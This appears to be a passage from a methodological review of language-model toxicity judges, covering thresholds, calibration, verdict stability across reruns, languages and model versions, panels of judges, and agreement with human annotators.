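The spread across prompt versions is about six percentage points, nearly as large as the crowd's toxic rate of 7.6%. Different prompts alone could therefore explain why one paper reports a toxic rate of 20% and another reports 26%. But no version came close to the crowd's rate. The choice of model affected this judge's operating point far more than the prompt's wording did.

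Changing the question had a much larger effect. On a set of Reddit conversations that other researchers had collected by searching for hateful keywords, Haiku flagged 47.6% of posts when asked about toxicity and 14.8% when asked about hate speech. Some difference is expected, since many insults aren't hate speech. It also shows that a modern judge does respond to the definition, which the early experiments of Schick and colleagues had left in doubt. But human annotators had labelled 23.6% of those posts as hate speech, so the judge underestimated hate speech here after overestimating toxicity in news comments by a factor of three. No general rule, such as dividing by three, will correct both errors.

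Changing a prompt without changing its meaning can still alter a model's judgments. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In four of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the swap turned a model that mostly raised false alarms into one that mostly missed harm, or the reverse. All four involved Gemma 2 9B or OLMo 2 7B. Paraphrasing the instructions had this effect in only one case.

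### Are the probabilities calibrated?

The argument for 0.5 requires $p$ to be a real probability. Researchers usually test this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They take the probability of whichever answer the model chose as its confidence, sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

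Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. A judge that was always 95% confident and right 80% of the time would have an ECE of 0.15.

All six open models in Hu's study were overconfident, with average calibration errors from 0.13 to 0.37. These averages can be misleading. OLMo had almost the lowest error of the six but missed more than half of the harmful items. Llama's error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones.

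Guard models do somewhat better but are far from calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them. When the models judged chatbot responses, the average error ran from 0.11 for the best to 0.28 for the worst. Several of the models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides $d$ by a constant $T$ before computing the probability. In Hu's study, the best $T$ for Llama was 9, which lowers the probability for a "yes" lead of 4.5 from 0.99 to 0.62. Using a suitable $T$ for each model reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But dividing $d$ by a positive number never changes its sign, so every verdict stays the same. Llama still flags 85% of the harmless items, but with lower probabilities.

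(Hu fitted $T$ on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one benchmark and applied it to others, and the gains were much smaller. For one guard model the error grew.)

Changing the verdicts requires adding something to $d$ or subtracting something from it. Liu and colleagues tried this with contextual calibration. They gave each guard model a message that contained only a space, recorded the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and divided the probabilities for each real message by those for the blank one. This moves the threshold for "unsafe" from 0.5 to the probability of "unsafe" that the model gave the blank message.

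Llama Guard 2 gave a blank user message a 1% probability of being unsafe, while one version of the guard model Aegis gave it 71%, although both normally use a threshold of 0.5. But a blank message isn't a dependable guide to the right threshold. The method lowered the calibration error for most models on user messages, but often raised it on chatbot responses, from 0.23 to 0.30 for Llama Guard 2.

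Even a judge that is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark may need a threshold other than 0.5 elsewhere. Half of Hu's items were harmful, as in the dataset on which Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores. Suppose a judge is calibrated on such a mix and then labels the outputs of a model that writes toxic text 2% of the time. Harmless texts are 49 times as common as toxic ones in those outputs, so the odds that a given text is toxic are 49 times lower than the judge's probability implies. The text is more likely toxic than not only if $d$ exceeds $\log 49$, or about 3.9, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.98 for $p$. (As before, this assumes that toxic and harmless texts each look the same in both collections.) A judge that answers "yes" whenever $p$ passes 0.5 can't make this adjustment unless its prompt or training provides it.

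### A threshold in words

Defenders of judges can accept all the mathematics and still prefer a judge because its prompt states the rule in words. Readers can argue about whether a comment should count as toxic if it is "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion", but all they know about a threshold of 0.55 is that it worked on some sample. When a toxic rate supports a decision about a product or a policy, the people affected can understand the written rule and object to it.

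They can add that human labels contain a threshold too. Yue's crowd rate is 7.6% when a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters say so. The rate would be 14.3% if 30% of raters were enough, and 1.6% if 80% were required. Individual raters also draw the line in different places, even when given the same definition.

Both points are fair, and the first is an advantage over a classifier whose definition is only implicit in its training labels. However, the wording specifies what to look for but not how much of it is enough to count as toxic. The crowd and Haiku were given identical wording, yet their rates differed by a factor of three. Among González-Bustamante's 15 judges, who also shared a single wording, rates differed by 36 points. A reader who approves of the definition still doesn't know which of these rates it supports.

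Describing the required strictness in words may not be a good way to adjust it either. *FlexGuard* (2026) reports that existing moderation models got substantially worse when the required strictness changed, even with a rubric for each level in the prompt. Tuning a threshold for each level didn't prevent this, so numeric thresholds aren't a sure fix either. The paper proposes a language model that gives a risk score from 0 to 100, with a threshold chosen for each use.

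It is probably best to use both a judge and an explicit threshold. The prompt would define toxicity, the judge would return a score instead of a yes or no, and the researcher would set the threshold using human labels and report it with the result. If the judge gives only a label, the researcher can use its measured error rates in the correction formula instead, because they describe the operating point however it was set.

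To test directly whether a judge removes the need for a threshold, researchers would first have people label a random, unfiltered sample of model outputs under the written definition. Several judges would then label the same texts, each using several prompts that mean the same thing, and the researchers would record $p$ for every text. Using half of the sample, they would find the threshold at which each combination of judge and prompt flags as many texts as people did, then check it on the other half and on a second collection. If the thresholds were all close to 0.5, researchers could safely leave them out. If they were scattered, the threshold would depend on the judge and the prompt, and a toxic rate reported without it would be incomplete.

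Yue's comments allow part of this test, although they are not model outputs, and a threshold of 0.5 does badly on them. Qwen's kappa rose from 0.10 to 0.22 when its threshold was set to flag as many comments as the crowd did. That is still poor agreement, and changing the threshold can't improve it much more, because Qwen often ranks the wrong comments highest. When flagging at the crowd's rate, all seven language models in the study flagged harmless comments with four or more words such as "you" and "your" at least three times as often as harmless comments with none.

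## Are the verdicts stable?

Setting a judge's threshold with human labels is useful only if the judge's verdicts then stay the same. A verdict can change even though the toxicity of the text hasn't. This can happen when someone reruns the judge on the same text, rewords or translates the text, or uses a different judge, or when the company that hosts the judge replaces the model with a new version.

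### The same text judged twice

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, was at its default. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the judge's own majority verdict. The verdict never changed on about a third of the questions, but on 28% of the questions, more than a fifth of the runs went against the majority.

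Toxicity verdicts should mostly be steadier than the verdicts in Yagubyan's test, which compared pairs of answers that were about equally good. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers between runs. Order can sway a judge that compares answers, but it isn't a factor when the judge rates a single text. Both models in the test are also old.

At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable word. That reduced the changes but did not end them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found the same when they asked 11 judges which of two chatbot answers was safer. Between runs at temperature zero, one judge changed none of its verdicts and GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7%. Part of the cause is that the software running the models processes requests in batches, and the arithmetic can differ slightly from batch to batch. This changes a verdict only when the judge's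 options are nearly tied.

These changes mostly cancel out when the verdicts are combined into a toxic rate. In the same experiment, each chatbot's win rate moved by less than one percentage point. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) ran a safety judge three times on identical outputs and got nearly the same average scores, and Yue's repeated runs of one prompt stayed within 0.3 points of each other.

The size of the remaining noise is easy to work out for a judge that samples its answers. If $p_i$ is the probability of "yes" for text $i$, the standard deviation of the toxic rate from one run to the next is

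$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Suppose that among 1,000 outputs, a judge always labels 10 toxic, labels another 20 toxic half the time, and always labels the rest harmless. The measured toxic rate will average 2% across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, so a single run can't reliably distinguish the model that produced these outputs from one with an average rate of 2.3%. With 10,000 outputs in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 0.07 points. A larger sample doesn't help anyone who acts on individual verdicts, such as a moderator deleting posts.

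### The same meaning in other words

Changes that have nothing to do with toxicity are harder to average away, because they can push every verdict in the same direction. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present a free tool from the research organisation RAND that makes altered copies of a text and records a judge's verdict on each. They tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick with four benchmarks (Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet on one), and no judge was reliable on all of them. Here are the average results for two benchmarks on which the judges mostly give yes-or-no safety verdicts:

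| Change to the text | Expected verdict, HarmBench | Expected verdict, FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines, spaces or indentation (three tests) | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite that should reverse the verdict | 63.3% | 50.0% |

A judge that is consistently wrong also scores badly here, so the fair comparison is with the unaltered texts in the top row. Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout does more damage than paraphrasing holds for HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did far more damage.

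Each test used only about ten texts, so neither pattern is well established. On a third benchmark, where judges rate student essays from 1 to 6, they gave the expected score to unaltered essays 37.5% of the time and to paraphrased ones 60% of the time. Paraphrasing an essay is very unlikely to make a judge more reliable, so the gap gives some idea of the noise. Judges were right less often on the essays than on the safety benchmarks, at least partly because giving a 4 instead of a 5 counts as wrong.

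Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had much more data, with 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about toxicity, self-harm and other safety topics. They put an apology in front of an answer ("I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this"), left the rest unchanged, and asked each model which version was safer. The right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always preferred the version with the apology, which won 97 percentage points more often than it lost. For GPT-4o the margin was 83 points. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

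The likely reason is that chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an apology is a good sign of a safe answer, except when the harmful answer follows anyway. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different chatbots and added the apology to all the answers from one of them, which raised that chatbot's win rate by up to 15 points. But wordier versions with the same meaning moved win rates by no more than 2.5 points, and in the near-identical pairs most judges that had a preference favoured the less wordy version.

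Apologies should have less effect on a judge that labels one text at a time. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for the apology decides the comparison. In a yes-or-no judgement, the same preference lowers the logit difference $d$ a little and changes the verdict only for borderline texts. The experiment didn't measure this effect, but it could still matter for research on safety measures. Training a chatbot to be safer often makes it apologise more, so part of a measured fall in toxicity might come from the apologies.

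### Six languages and six criteria

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of stability in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They collected 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as whether to grant someone a loan, and 56 requests involving violence, extremism, crime and similar harms. They generated an answer to each with GPT-4o mini, then used Google Translate to put every request and answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

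Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response: whether it was safe, was helpful, refused the request, gave enough warnings, explained itself and handled cultural details properly. The table compares each judge's safety verdicts across the six languages. Agreement is the share of matching verdicts, and alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Judge | Advice, agreement | Advice, alpha | Violence, agreement | Violence, alpha |
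|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | undefined | 84.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
| Command-A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |

Command-A's verdicts on advice look almost perfectly steady by one measure and almost random by the other. To see why, let $D_o$ be the observed share of pairs of verdicts that differ, and $D_e$ the share that would differ if the same labels were dealt out at random. Then

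$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

If a share $q$ of the labels is "unsafe", the expected disagreement $D_e$ is about $2q(1-q)$. Command-A has an observed disagreement $D_o$ of 1.33% and an alpha of 0.09, so its $D_e$ must be about 1.46%, which means it labelled only about 0.7% of the responses unsafe. Command-A agreed with itself 98.67% of the time, only slightly more than the 98.54% expected from a program that labelled responses unsafe at random at the same rate.

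Alpha also gives the chance that a response flagged in one language is flagged in another. That chance is $q + \alpha(1-q)$, which is about 10% for Command-A. Llama 3.3 70B had slightly lower raw agreement, but by the same calculation about half of its flags recurred. When toxicity is rare, alpha is roughly the share of flags that recur in another language. Two runs could therefore both report a toxic rate of 0.7% but flag almost entirely different texts.

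(A low alpha for a rare label is itself uncertain. Command-A's rests on about 13 "unsafe" verdicts out of 1,800, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot. GPT-4o mini gave every response about advice the same label, which leaves nothing to correct for chance.)

Every judge with a defined alpha for both kinds of content gave more stable verdicts on violence than on advice. The violence set was also easier, because GPT-4o mini mostly refused those requests and a refusal is easy to recognise in any language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that verdicts were most stable where a judge could point to particular words, as with refusals, and least stable on cultural sensitivity. Toxicity verdicts are therefore probably fairly stable for open insults and threats, and less stable for condescension or insinuation.

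In one example, GPT-4o mini predicted a loan applicant's credit score in a single sentence. Gemini rated the English version safe but the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a disclaimer, though neither version had one.

The judges were no more consistent when the language stayed the same. GPT-4o mini wrote ten variations of each response about advice, and alpha for safety ranged from 0.08 to 0.65 across judges. Some of the changes in verdict may be legitimate, since some variations were more enthusiastic or more cautious, and confident financial advice is arguably less safe than hedged advice. Other changes may be due to chance, since the judges ran at their default temperatures and the study didn't measure how much their verdicts vary on identical text.

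### Sixty language varieties

A model's verdicts can also be consistent but wrong. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) took English statements that people had rated for toxicity and converted them into 60 language varieties, including nine kinds of Arabic, 11 of English and more than 20 of Finnish. Translation software and rule-based programs produced all of the texts except one set, which a Bengali speaker from Dhaka rephrased aloud. Three small models (3.8 billion to about 8 billion parameters) rated each statement from 1 to 5.

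The judges' dialect consistency averaged 96.2%, but their agreement with the human ratings averaged only 49.2%, so a researcher who checked only consistency would have thought they were excellent. Agreement was this low even with the ratings sorted into just three levels, where random guessing would get about a third right.

The 96% is also weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. Faisal and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the average difference in accuracy between a standard language and its dialects from 100%, rather than by counting how many verdicts stayed the same. A judge that was right about one half of the statements in standard Finnish and about the other half in a dialect would score 100%, even though every verdict had changed. When accuracy is around 50% everywhere, the differences can't be very large. One judge, NeMo, had an accuracy of 53% on standard Latvian and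 39% on East Latvian, and still scored 86% for consistency.

Larger models may well do better on both counts, but the two measures would still answer different questions.

### Different judges

González-Bustamante's 15 judges labelled between 51% and 87% of the same tweets toxic, so the measured rate depends on the choice of judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that disagreement between judges isn't always noise. Their six judges agreed 74% of the time on the safety of English-language advice, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. On violence, they agreed 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60.

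Much of the disagreement about advice came from Claude Haiku, which labeled most of the responses unsafe while the other judges labeled most of them safe. Its stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Its alpha across languages was the highest of the six, so it applied this rule fairly consistently. It may even have followed the instructions better than the others, because the prompt lists advice in regulated fields as an example of unsafe content. The other judges apparently applied that part of the prompt less strictly.

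Hate speech verdicts also vary between systems. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Perspective and two companies' moderation services, on sentences built from a quantifier ("all" or "some"), a group and a hateful phrase. According to a summary by the University of Pennsylvania, the systems were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about groups defined by education, interests or class. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to call a sentence hate speech. Two researchers using different judges could therefore disagree about which groups a model insults most, even if they evaluated the same outputs.

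### When the judge gets a new version

Researchers often have to change judges, because most of the popular ones are hosted services that a company can change or withdraw, as with Perspective.

There is little direct evidence on how much a new version changes toxicity verdicts, but comparisons of related models give some indication. GPT-4o mini and the newer GPT-4.1 mini picked the same winner for 76% of Yagubyan's questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Agreement on toxicity is probably higher, because those contests were close. A new version can also keep one bias while changing another. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, an apology swayed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o by similar amounts (15 and 13 points), but the order of the answers moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rates by 4 points and GPT-4o's by 15.

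Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear versions, and they want researchers to disclose the parameters and system prompt (the standing instructions) of any language model that judges toxicity. Prompts need version numbers as much as models do. Hartmann and colleagues cite EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, as a working example. Its contributors raise a test's version number whenever they make a change that would affect results, and they log the date and reason.

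Using a model with fixed weights prevents version changes, but its verdicts can still vary slightly. Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, changed 4.2% of its verdicts at temperature zero in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment. Reproducing a toxic rate exactly would require the same software as well as the same weights, and perhaps the same hardware. For most purposes, the precautions that Pozzobon and colleagues proposed for Perspective would work equally well for a judge: publishing the outputs and using a fixed set of control texts. Publishing the probability of "yes" for each output would also let others see which verdicts are most likely to change in a rerun.

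### Panels of judges

The usual response to unstable verdicts is to take a vote, most simply by running one judge several times. In Yagubyan's study, it took a majority vote over 11 runs to match the long-run verdict about 95% of the time. Three runs would have been enough if the verdict on every question had changed at the average rate of 13.6%, but the changes were concentrated in a few very close cases. For toxicity, this suggests repeating only the borderline texts, although the long-run verdict on a near-tie may not mean much.

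Repeating a judge can't correct a mistake that it makes every time. A panel of different judges might, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the errors of $n$ judges all have the same variance $v$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error is then $v\,(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. The same variance would result from this many independent judges:

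$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

However many judges join the panel, $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't rise above $1/\rho$.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine judges from seven model families were when they had to decide how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On one dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On another, the majority was right 77.7% of the time and the best single judge 84.2%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first dataset. Kohli calculates that there would have been fewer than one such item if their errors had been independent.

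Newer and better judges may make more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between answers in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, which makes the three together about as informative as 1.4 independent judges. The majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average single judge. With only 300 pairs, that gap is too small to show that voting hurts, but voting clearly didn't help. Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the human labels, since good judges would all be marked wrong wherever a label is wrong.

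Mixing strong and weak judges worked better. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges, and its majority vote was right on 71.3% of the same pairs. It was more accurate than any other panel they tried on this dataset, but only about as accurate as an average member of the GPT, Claude and Grok trio.

Panels sometimes beat their best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed every individual judge, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding another prompt. In the Judge Reliability Harness, the best panel of three only matched the best single judges on altered agent transcripts,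 at 90.6% accuracy.

Combining judges in a panel can cancel biases that point in opposite directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel from Command R Plus, which mostly ignored the added phrases, and two judges with opposite preferences about the order of answers. This panel was much harder to sway than most single judges or panels of all the large or all the small models. It still didn't fully resist apologies, because few judges are biased against them. A panel of the seven language models in Yue's study would likewise keep flagging harmless comments that contain several words such as "you", since all seven made that mistake.

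A panel also can't settle what counts as toxic. If five judges allow financial advice and Haiku doesn't, the majority simply adopts the more lenient rule, and a panel with more judges like Haiku would adopt the stricter one. (Researchers use panels against favouritism too, which is a separate problem.)

Researchers can still use splits within a panel to choose which texts to give to human labellers first. They should also include some texts with unanimous verdicts, because Kohli's nine judges were wrong about 9% of the time when they all agreed, and further votes from the same judges would not have revealed those errors.

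## Do the verdicts match human judgement?

A judge's verdicts can be consistent and still differ from people's, so researchers compare the two. The results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from which people labelled the texts and what instructions they had.

### The advantage of familiar labels

Yue's comparison of news comments is the largest with current models. Detoxify, a conventional classifier, matched the crowd's judgements better than Claude Haiku 5.5 did when both flagged about as many comments as the crowd. But Detoxify was trained on comments labelled by Jigsaw's crowd workers, while Haiku was given only a prompt.

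An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests how much this familiarity helps. They tested two judges, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, on HateXplain, a collection of posts with human labels. They also fine-tuned two small classifiers, BERT and HateBERT (a version of BERT with extra training on abusive text), on other posts from the same collection. The published F1 scores are 0.81 and 0.82 for the classifiers, and 0.64 and 0.48 for the judges.

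However, these scores seem to mix two different measures. Llama's 0.48 can't be the F1 for toxic posts. Combined with its accuracy of 63%, it would mean that harmless posts correctly left unflagged made up 46% of the collection, but Llama left only 11% of the harmless posts unflagged. All the published figures fit together if about 59% of the posts are toxic, the classifiers' scores are F1 for toxic posts alone, and the judges' scores are the average of F1 for toxic posts and F1 for harmless ones. The table gives both measures for every instrument, calculated on that basis:

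| Instrument | Accuracy | Toxic posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | F1, toxic posts | F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on HateXplain | 78% | 80% | 25% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| HateBERT, trained on HateXplain | 78% | 84% | 31% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B as judge | 71% | 97% | 67% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 63% | 99% | 89% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| HateBERT, trained on another dataset | 59% | 77% | 66% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
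| BERT, trained on another dataset | 57% | 87% | 86% | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The judges nearly match the classifiers on F1 for toxic posts, but even a program that flagged every post would score 0.75 here. The average is more informative, and by that measure the classifiers trained on HateXplain are clearly ahead. The judges caught almost every toxic post but also flagged most of the harmless ones.

The bottom two rows are more relevant for measuring a new model's outputs. When trained on a different dataset, the same classifiers were less accurate than either judge and no more accurate than flagging every text. A small classifier is therefore a good choice for researchers with plenty of labelled texts of the kind they are measuring. Without such labels, a judge may do better, although neither of these judges did well.

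Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce the judges' false alarms with a method called MetaTox. It extracts short statements from known toxic posts, such as "white lives matter is against black lives matter", and stores them as a network. For each new post, it adds related statements to the judge's prompt. This cut Qwen's false-positive rate on HateXplain from 67% to 32%. By the same calculation as before, the share of toxic posts it caught also fell, from 97% to about 77%. The researchers told the judge in the prompt that a post with no related statements was more likely to be harmless, so some of the improvement probably came from a stricter threshold. But the judge also ranked posts better, with the area under its precision-recall curve rising from 0.76 to 0.84.

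### Severity ratings in 28 languages

Yes-or-no labels can't show whether a judge recognises degrees of toxicity. In *RTP-LX* (2025), de Wynter, Watts and colleagues collected human severity ratings in 28 languages. They had professional translators adapt 1,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, replacing American references with local ones where that made sense. For languages other than English, they added prompts that contained no profanity, were hard to translate into English, and could lead to an answer that offended native speakers. In Thailand, for example, even a neutral question about the role of a monarch can be sensitive.

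Three annotators per language rated each text from 1 to 5 for toxicity and from 1 to 3 for seven harms, such as insults, violence and microaggressions (subtle slights, like asking someone "where are you really from?"). Ten language models, all old now, received the same rubric with examples. The main measure of agreement was a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in ratings more than small ones.

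Average kappa between annotators was 0.62. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to that, with an average of about 0.40. The true gap is probably a little wider than 0.22 points, because the study compared annotators with one another but each model with the annotators' majority rating. A majority rating is usually less erratic than one person's, so it is easier to match.

Exact agreement gave a very different ranking. Llama Guard, an early guard model, matched the human ratings most often of the ten models but had the second-lowest kappa. It almost never flagged harmless text, but it failed to detect toxicity and insults. At the other extreme, Gemma 2B rated up to 40% of harmless completions above the minimum. Newer versions of a model tended to do better than older ones, but larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. Agreement was up to about 10% lower in languages with less text online.

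Joh and colleagues relied on RTP-LX when they chose a language model over Perspective for their study of immigration posts. The correlations with human ratings that they reported for GPT-4.1 nano and Gemma 3 4B come from the English part of that dataset. They didn't compare the models' ratings with human toxicity ratings of the immigration posts or run Perspective on the same texts. These correlations therefore support using a language model for severity ratings, but they don't show that Gemma was more accurate than Perspective or that it worked as well on immigration posts as on RTP-LX.

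A high correlation with human ratings also doesn't show that the toxic rate is accurate. If a judge rated every text one point higher than people did, the correlation would be 1, but too many texts would pass any fixed cut-off. A constant error like this would do little harm to Joh and colleagues' analysis, because they were studying whose toxicity rose or fell. An error that varied by topic would be more serious. They found that users who became more toxic moved towards alarmist posts about immigration, while those who became less toxic moved towards law and policy. If Gemma overrated the toxicity of alarmist posts, however rude they were, it would exaggerate that pattern. Human ratings of a few hundred posts from each group of topics would have tested this. The team had people label 300 posts, but only to check the filter that picked out posts about immigration.

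### Implied hostility

Language-model judges should do best on text that is hostile but contains no offensive words. A word list caught only about 24% of the toxic prompts in RTP-LX, so a method that takes meaning into account could catch many more.

In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023), Wen, Ke and colleagues found that Perspective missed 73% of the toxic posts from a collection of implicit hate speech, while a prompted language model missed only 11%. But the test didn't measure false alarms. Zhao and colleagues included the harmless posts from the same collection, and their judges wrongly flagged 48% and 78% of them. A BERT classifier trained on that collection flagged 14%. The two studies tested different language models, so their results can't simply be combined, but a low miss rate on its own may only mean that a judge flags nearly everything that sounds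 political.

The RTP-LX results are less encouraging. Most of the ten models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well, but none easily detected microaggressions, bias or attacks on identity. The models tended to choose the lowest or highest rating and skip the middle one, which often fits a remark that is harmful only in context. A model that does this can give a polite slight the same rating as an open threat, or miss the slight altogether.

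Sometimes the judge lacks the background knowledge to understand a remark. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a post used the fractions 1/6 and 5/6 to stir up hostility between Black and white people. The unaided judge mistook it for a statistical analysis and labelled it harmless. Retrieving similar posts made the problem worse, because they also contained statistics. When given MetaTox's short statements about race and violence, the judge labelled the post correctly.

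*PolygloToxicityPrompts*, from the research institute Ai2, compared Perspective with Llama Guard and found that their scores were correlated. Perspective was better at detecting open toxicity and hate speech, while Llama Guard could pick up subtler problems, such as an inappropriate web address. Such an address may be unsafe, but it isn't rude, so detecting it shouldn't count as a gain in measuring toxicity. The paper concluded that safety and toxicity are related but distinct.

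### Harmless mentions, quotations and refusals

Developers train chatbots to be careful about race, religion and gender, and some researchers suspect that this makes them label text toxic whenever it mentions a minority group. The ToxiGen dataset is useful for testing this. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes it as more than 270,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, some toxic and some benign. Any benign statement that a chatbot labels toxic is therefore about one of these groups.

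In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) tested nine models on ToxiGen. Llama 2 7B Chat flagged 46% of the benign statements as toxic, Phi-3.5 mini 20%, Qwen2.5-7B 4% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 1%. The version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training flagged 53%, so instruction training doesn't necessarily make a model over-flag, and here it seems to have almost eliminated the problem.

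But Llama 3.1 8B is also the judge that flagged 89% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. The two studies used different prompts, which could account for some of the gap. ToxiGen may also be easy for newer models because it has been public since 2022 and could have been in their training data. The study that used it measured agreement with its existing labels, not with new human ratings. Real posts are also messier than generated ones, which is another likely reason for the gap. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a false alarm, a post telling people to forget a "white nationalist mess". The writer is rejecting the extremists, but the post contains several words that are common in hateful posts. Mentioning a group may cause few false alarms by itself but many more when combined with angry political language.

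Reducing false alarms can also make a detector miss more toxic prompts. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) reports that Llama Guard caught only 5% of toxic prompts in the ToxicChat dataset when its threshold was set to flag only one harmless prompt in 1,000. A detector based on the probabilities of the first word in a chatbot's reply caught 43%. The difference suggests that a model can contain useful information about toxicity that its official label doesn't reflect.

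Quoted abuse raises a different problem, because the researcher may ask the wrong question, which the judge then answers correctly. If a chatbot writes "You should never call a colleague vermin", the text quotes an insult without insulting anyone. A judge could reasonably answer "yes" if asked whether the text contains offensive language, but should answer "no" if asked whether the writer is being offensive. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a closely related problem outside toxicity. When one model in a cooperating group reported another's mistake, a judge that looked for false statements counted the mistake against the model that reported it. Three capable judges reproduced the error when their labels were scored the same way, so a stronger judge would not have fixed it.

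That error also depended on the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison instead of adding random noise. Toxicity research runs the same risk if a safety measure makes a chatbot quote more insults in order to reject them.

Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge. Like Perspective, a language model given only one sentence can't determine who is speaking to whom. Human annotators given the same sentence can't either, so high agreement between them and the model could mean that both are guessing in the same way.

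Refusals like those in the HELM Safety tests also complicate a comparison with human labels. Suppose a judge refuses to label 100 of 1,000 texts and labels 810 of the other 900 correctly. Its accuracy is 90% if the researcher leaves out the refusals and 81% if they count as errors. The lower figure is the better guide for someone who needs a label for every text. A researcher who counts refusals as "toxic" may get an accuracy above 81%, but should report this choice, because the toxicity measure then depends partly on which texts the judge refuses to label.

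### Which people count?

All of these comparisons treat the human label as correct, but people disagree. Even Vidgen and colleagues' trained annotators differed widely in how many of the same tweets they called toxic. Some of that variation may come from carelessness, and some comes from annotators' different standards and experience of the language they are rating.

de Wynter and colleagues cite earlier research that traced bias in hate speech detection to annotators who weren't sensitive to African-American English. An annotator who doesn't know a dialect can mistake friendly teasing for abuse, and a classifier trained on the resulting labels will learn the mistake. Judges have trouble with dialects too, as Faisal and colleagues found.

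The majority label can depend on who the annotators are. Suppose a remark offends 80% of the people in the group it refers to and 10% of everyone else. If the group makes up a fifth of the annotators, 24% will call the remark toxic and the majority label will be "not toxic". If the group makes up three fifths, 52% will call it toxic and the label will be "toxic". Neither result is a mistake, and a platform for the general public and a forum for members of that group might reasonably use different labels.

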